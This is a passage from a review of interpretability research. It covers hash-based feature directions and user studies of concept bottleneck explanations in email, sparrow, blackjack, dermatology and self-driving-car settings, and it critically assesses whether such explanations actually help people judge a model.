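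Storing a learned direction for every feature in every layer would take too much memory, so the program computes each direction from the feature's number. It writes the number in binary and, for each coordinate, counts the 1s among a fixed selection of digits. All coordinates have the same size, and the sign is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. For example, feature 6 is 110 in binary, so a coordinate based on the first and third digits has a count of one and is negative.

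With 1,024 coordinates, this yields about a million directions, and any two overlap by at most about 0.06, where 1 would mean identical. The first 1,024 features use the coordinate axes. To find the active features, the program scores a first group, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those.

Mack and colleagues trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They estimate that matching an ordinary model's performance takes 8 to 14 times as much compute, mainly because training needs 7 to 9 times as many tokens. They also compared their models' features with those of sparse autoencoders fitted to ordinary models. In three small tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, flipping the answer took fewer edits with their models' features. Steering with these features also reached a higher peak concept score, about 0.23 against 0.18, and damaged fluency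 less.

On a standard benchmark, the new features were better at detecting known properties and almost never showed absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one covers them. They did worse on automated interpretation, which tests how well a language model can describe what activates a feature. High and low values of the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues count them as two features. An analyst can thus be certain that the MLP receives only the listed features, but working out what each one means is harder than with a sparse autoencoder.

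## Do concept explanations help people judge a model?

Nearly all the corrections described so far came from simulated experts who knew the true concept values. Real users have to decide whether to believe a prediction. A concept explanation helps them if it leads them to accept more correct predictions and reject more wrong ones, or if it helps them anticipate what the model will do next.

### Emails and sparrows

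In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model with 705 people recruited online. Of these, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 sorted sparrow photographs into two species. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The model used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails or "white throat" and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of every ten. The table shows people's accuracy with four kinds of support.

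| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can switch on or off | 83% | 83% |

For emails, every kind of support was significantly better than none, but for sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were. Concepts were not significantly better than the label alone in either task.

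Concepts helped more when the model was wrong about an email. People who saw concepts they could not change classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). People with no support did about as well as those who saw the concepts, so the concepts seem to have made people less likely to be misled by a wrong label, rather than better at spotting fraud. The model was wrong about only a fifth of the emails, so this 13-point gain adds 2.6 points to overall accuracy.

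People who could switch concepts mostly used the option as intended. They changed 33% of the sparrow concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. They were 88% accurate on sparrow photographs where they changed at least one concept and 79% accurate on the others. For emails, changing concepts made no difference to accuracy. Bogani and colleagues suggest that the email concepts were too subjective. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts themselves and agreed on 90% of the sparrow labels but only 74% of the email labels.

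About a third of the people who could switch concepts never did so. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But people who chose to use the concepts may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because excluding the non-users brought no comparable improvement for emails. Their detailed results make that argument less convincing, since the exclusion raised the odds ratio for a correct answer, compared with unaided people, from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for sparrows.

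The non-users' accuracy also suggests self-selection. The averages imply that they identified about 77% of the sparrows, while the group with fixed concepts identified 82% from the same information. With only 30 non-users, this gap could be due to chance.

The concepts did not change people's overall trust in the model. However, compared with people who saw only the label, those who switched concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 4 instead of 5 for sparrows and 3.5 instead of 4 for emails. This was only one of eight statements, so it is at most a hint of lower trust. Lower trust may have been reasonable, because about 40% of the concepts the model reported in test photographs of the two species were absent.

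### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, partly because of an earlier study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 125 online workers marked which concepts they saw in photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. A formula turned their answers into scores for four possible scenes, and the scene with the highest score counted as their guess at the model's prediction. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

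| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output by marking the concepts in a photograph and applying a formula to them. They used only photographs for which the true concept values led to the model's prediction, so a person who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, while guessing would give 25%. Even so, concepts were barely better than examples and took longer to use.

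When the workers could choose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32. This limit reflects the workers' stated preferences, but their ability to recognise concepts was already falling as explanations grew from 8 to 16 concepts.

A short list of findings is not much use to a doctor if the findings are wrong. *ReCAP* (2026) points out that most methods that select concepts one at a time assume the concept predictor is always right. It aims for explanations brief enough for a clinician to review that contain only findings that agree with the image.

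### Blackjack players and dermatologists

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards. Half the players got a model with 99% test accuracy, and half got one with 81%. Some saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and others could both see the concepts and adjust them with sliders.

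Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test). Adding sliders did not significantly increase it further, and fewer than half of the people given sliders used them. With 13 players per group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Concepts also made players agree with the model more often, which helps only when the model is right. Players who used the sliders also agreed with it more, but they were more accurate only with the worse model. Furby and colleagues see a risk that people will trust the model too much, especially if they know little about the task.

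In a second study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model diagnosed 70% of these photographs correctly. The doctors agreed with its original diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they left the concept sliders unchanged and 65.6% of the time when they moved them. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy. But the doctors may have used the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis, in which case the sliders did not cause the disagreement. No group worked without the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped.

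The corrections did not reproduce the gains Koh and colleagues found with a simulated expert. They usually made the concept scores more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's predictions, except with the worse blackjack model. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the predicted diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and the model rely on different concepts. They also classify about half of the doctors' changes and two thirds of the players' as exploration rather than correction, so the final slider position did not always reflect what the person believed.

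A larger medical study did find a benefit over plain AI advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists examined 16 images of melanomas and moles. Explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of lesion, by 2.8 percentage points compared with the same kind of AI advice without explanations. The differences between concepts and the label alone in the email and sparrow studies were about as large, at two to four points, so concepts may well have a small benefit that those studies could not establish.

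### A self-driving car

Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) tested concept explanations on a real road vehicle. Their concept-wrapper network, CW-Net, is the earlier design with which Rountree and colleagues compared CCW-Net. The researchers insert it into the middle of a planner, the neural network that chooses the car's path:

1. The planner's first layers summarise the data from cameras and laser sensors.
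2. CW-Net turns this summary into concept scores, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses these scores to choose a path.
4. A display shows the concepts to the person in the car.

According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes to copy the original planner's decisions.

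In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) describes two cases from tests with a safety driver. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was none. In the other, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the display indicated that the planner was not responding to the cyclist. The driver became more cautious, and later analysis showed that a backup safety system had applied the brakes. These cases show how an explanation can correct a driver's false belief, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

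The researchers also ran online simulations for non-experts, based on driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT AeroAstro's release accompanying the paper's publication in *Nature* in September 2026 says that the explanations significantly improved these participants' predictions of what the car would do, but it gives no figures for the size of the improvement.

The display's value to the driver depends on how well CW-Net detects each concept. According to MIT AeroAstro, CW-Net's large training set lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But if it missed cyclists, the display would show none whether or not the original planner responded to them, so it would be poor evidence about that planner.

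Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the planner acts only on the concepts. But the displayed concepts may not explain most of the decision, since present concepts accounted for only a third of CW-Net's effect in Rountree and colleagues' main driving comparison.

### Helpful explanations that are wrong about the model

The sparrow study shows how an explanation can help people while misdescribing the model. Bogani and colleagues renamed some concepts to make them easier to understand. The detector they called "crested head" had been trained on labels for "brown crown", and the one they called "warm-coloured eyebrow" on labels for a yellow nape. People who looked for a crest were therefore checking the shape of the head, although the model had learned to detect its colour.

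The concepts may have helped because they taught people about sparrows. Before the task, everyone saw three example photographs of each species. The groups with concepts also got a list describing the six features and the species each one indicated, but the label-only group did not. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the list, which would have been just as useful without a model. The email study has the same problem. A fairer comparison would give everyone the list and vary only whether people see which features the model detected.

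Explanations can also be right about the model and still not help people much, as with the formulas that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how correct an explanation was to test whether correctness affects how much it helps. They showed 200 people artificial line graphs with highlighting meant to show which part a simulated classifier had based its decision on. The highlighting overlapped with the correct part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People then predicted the classifier's decisions on new graphs.

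People's predictions were less accurate when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some people predicted much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the classifier's rule incorrectly. The study tested highlights, so the same levels may not apply to concepts. The result still suggests that a small gain in faithfulness can make no noticeable difference to users. Plainly wrong explanations can do harm. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which deliberately incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at classifying birds.

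Users' impressions don't reliably show whether an explanation is working. In the study by Baer and colleagues, people's ratings were related to how well they predicted the classifier only when the highlighting was fully correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also notes that explanations can make people more confident and make an AI system seem more useful without improving people's decisions.

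An improvement in people's decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. A display that lists bone spurs may remind radiologists to look for them, and so improve their diagnoses, even if the model grades x-rays by scanner marks. The radiologists would have no warning that the model could fail with a new scanner.
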